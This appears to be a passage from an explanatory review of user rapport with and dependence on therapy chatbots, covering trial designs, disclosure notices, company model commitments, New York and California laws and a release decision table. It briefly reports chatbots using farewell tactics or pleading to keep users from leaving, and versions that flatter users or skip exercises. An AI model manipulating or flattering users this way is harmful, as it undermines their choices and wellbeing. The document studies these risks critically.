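A direct test would randomly assign users to a friendly or a plain version of a chatbot for a month, then have both versions make one sensible suggestion and one poor but harmless one. Suppose 60% of the plain version's users accept the sensible suggestion and 20% accept the poor one. If the figures for the friendly version are 75% and 21%, rapport has made users more willing to accept good advice. If they are 75% and 35%, users have become more compliant in general. The researchers should tell everyone about the poor suggestion immediately afterwards.

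### Does it help to tell users that they are talking to an AI?

Labeling a chatbot honestly doesn't seem to weaken users' alliance with it much. Neither the disguised coaches in Barger's study nor the labels in the Swedish feedback trial made a detectable difference to scores, although a moderate effect could have gone undetected in either study.

This should reassure developers who worry that honesty will drive users away, but it gives lawmakers less reason to hope that a reminder will prevent unhealthy attachment. Most people who are attached to a companion already know that it is software, though they may be wrong about other things, such as whether it misses them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who talked with the friendlier versions came to see AI as more conscious, and a notice that the model is an AI would not correct that belief.

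A more useful notice would cover what users are likely to get wrong. It could explain that the bot does not suffer when they leave, that it may forget or misremember earlier sessions, and, where true, that staff may read the chat. Researchers could randomly assign users to see this notice weekly, a bare "I am an AI" weekly, or a single notice at the start. The main outcome should be whether users answer questions about the system correctly a month later. The notice is meant to inform users, so it has worked if they answer correctly, even if their bond with the bot is as strong as before.

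### Could a bond with a chatbot displace human relationships?

In *Relationship-Centered Care*, Shukla, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to strengthening the bond at all. They start from self-determination theory, an account of motivation in which people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (feeling connected with other people and that they belong). They argue that even a well-designed chatbot can offer only the appearance of relatedness.

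The chatbot is also easier to talk to than a person because it is always available and never judges. Someone who is unwell may therefore start taking their troubles to it instead of to family, friends or a therapist, which weakens the relationships that long-term recovery depends on. Shukla and colleagues call this relational displacement, and they see it as the predictable result of designing for engagement between one user and one machine, not as the user's failing.

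One proposal is to judge a system by its effect on all of the user's relationships. The app's introduction would present it as a bridge to human care. A button would help the user draft a message to someone they trust, replacing the prompt to share feelings with the bot. The user could work through a standard exercise on gloomy thoughts with a friend, or use the bot to rehearse a difficult conversation. The main behavioural measure of success would be how often the user has supportive contact with other people and how good that contact is, rather than how faithfully they follow the program.

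The argument depends on chatbots displacing people, but Fang and colleagues found only a correlation between heavier use and less human contact. Worry about displacement is common, though it isn't evidence that displacement happens. In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) report that participants in their work on end-of-life planning and peer support cared less about technical accuracy than about effects on relationships, including whether AI would support human connection or subtly displace it.

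Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested their model, and they acknowledge that steering people away from the bot could harm those who are in acute crisis or have no human support. A trial could give the message-drafting button to a random half of a chatbot's users and compare the two groups' contact with other people after two months.

Making more human contact the main goal for every user is also in tension with autonomy, because the developer has chosen the goal for them. A person who came for help with insomnia did not ask for a busier social life, and someone with an abusive family may have good reasons to see less of them. It would be better to offer everyone the features that encourage contact with other people, let users ignore them, and measure contact mainly to detect harm.

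### The case for letting adults choose

Adults spend their evenings with novels, pets and prayer without having to prove that it improves their social lives. On this view, a relationship with a chatbot deserves the same respect. A developer who makes a bot colder to prevent attachment takes comfort from many users to protect a few, and the people with nobody else to talk to lose the most. Even De Freitas and colleagues, who are not advocates for companion apps, cite their earlier finding that talking with an AI companion can relieve loneliness because people feel heard.

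In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendlier models neither improved nor worsened emotional health. This weakens the claim that withholding warmth deprives people of a benefit, but it also suggests that the average user hardly needed protection from warmth.

The argument from choice is strongest for relationships that people enter knowingly and can end easily. It doesn't justify the farewell tactics, because a user who says goodbye has just chosen to leave and the tactics work against that choice. It also supports letting users set limits in advance. Someone could tell the bot on a calm afternoon to end conversations at eleven at night, and the bot would then enforce the user's decision instead of the developer's.

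*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, by a writer at OpenAI, describes a middle course between coldness and simulated romance. ChatGPT may use familiar words such as "think" and "remember" but has no invented backstory, romantic interests or fear of death. The piece argues that those features would invite unhealthy dependence. Some adults want them in a companion and will find the restriction paternalistic. The restriction is easier to defend for a therapy chatbot, because patients can do the exercises without these features.

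### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has listed human agency as one of five core values since 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage under which a model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but should not treat its guess about what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would be "risking paternalism or worse".

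This is close to what a good therapist does, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In October 2025, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. These tests grade the model's replies, so they can't show whether users became less reliant on it.

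Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who wants working code doesn't have to take a programming lesson. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. To check whether users endorse their reliance, an evaluator can survey them when they are not upset and ask whether they are happy with how much they rely on the bot.

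Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model undermined users' judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It concludes that the potential for this appears to be increasing.

### What New York and California require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. When a conversation starts, and at least every three hours while it continues, operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

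California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that operators must tell adults the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it was human. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and publish their protocol for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is an AI and suggest a break, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Users injured by an operator's violation of the law can sue.

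A three-hour reminder will miss most users. In Fang and colleagues' trial, even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day.

From 1 July 2027, California operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. The reports must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and the protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts (Counsel Stack, *California § 22603*, 2026). Operators must measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret on its own, since it could double because more users are in danger, because detection has improved or because the app has twice as many users.

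According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have prohibited reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits. The final law includes neither provision. As a result, neither state requires providers to measure dependence, the alliance or what their chatbots do when users say goodbye.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further set of bills to protect children online, which include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Makers of therapy chatbots also have to consider AB 489, a California law on AI that impersonates licensed professionals, which the law firm Epstein Becker Green discusses alongside SB 243.

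### A decision table for a product team

Suppose a team plans to randomly assign users to the current version of a therapy chatbot or a new one for eight weeks. It will measure the alliance with the WAI-SR, benefit with a symptom questionnaire, and dependence by users' separation distress and contact with other people. Before the trial, the team checks the five conditions for autonomy, and it should exclude any version that pleads with users to stay.

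The team also decides in advance how to treat unclear results. Under a cautious rule, benefit counts as up only if its confidence interval excludes zero, and otherwise as down. Dependence counts as down only if its interval rules out a rise larger than a set margin, and otherwise as up.

| Alliance | Benefit | Dependence | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Down | Release the new version and repeat the measurements after six months. |
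| Up | Up | Up | Hold it back. Test its features separately to find one that helps without raising dependence. |
| Up | Down | Down | Keep the old version. Check whether the new one flatters users or skips exercises. |
| Up | Down | Up | Drop the new version. Return its users to the old one gradually and with notice, because some may be attached to it. |
| Down | Up | Down | Release it, unless many more users left. The score may have fallen because the bot disagrees with users more often. |
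| Down | Up | Up | Hold it back. Users may lean on it for decisions without liking it, so add practice in coping alone and test again. |
| Down | Down | Down | Keep the old version. Dependence may have fallen only because people stopped using the bot. |
| Down | Down | Up | Drop it and contact the users affected. Look for anything that makes the bot hard to leave. |

The team decides whether to release, hold back or drop a version based on how much users benefit from it and how dependent on it they become. The alliance score mainly helps the team work out why a version succeeded or failed.

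In this invented example, each version has 1,000 users. The new version brings up personal details from earlier conversations, such as the name of the user's dog. After eight weeks, its users score 0.2 points higher on the alliance measure, almost entirely because of the bond items. On a 27-point depression scale they are 0.1 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 points better to 0.5 points worse. Their separation distress is 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 3.5 to 8.5. The team had set 3 points as the largest acceptable rise.

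Alliance and dependence are therefore up and benefit counts as down, so the team drops this version. The next version could still remember the user's goal and last week's exercise, but not the dog, and the team would put it through the same trial.
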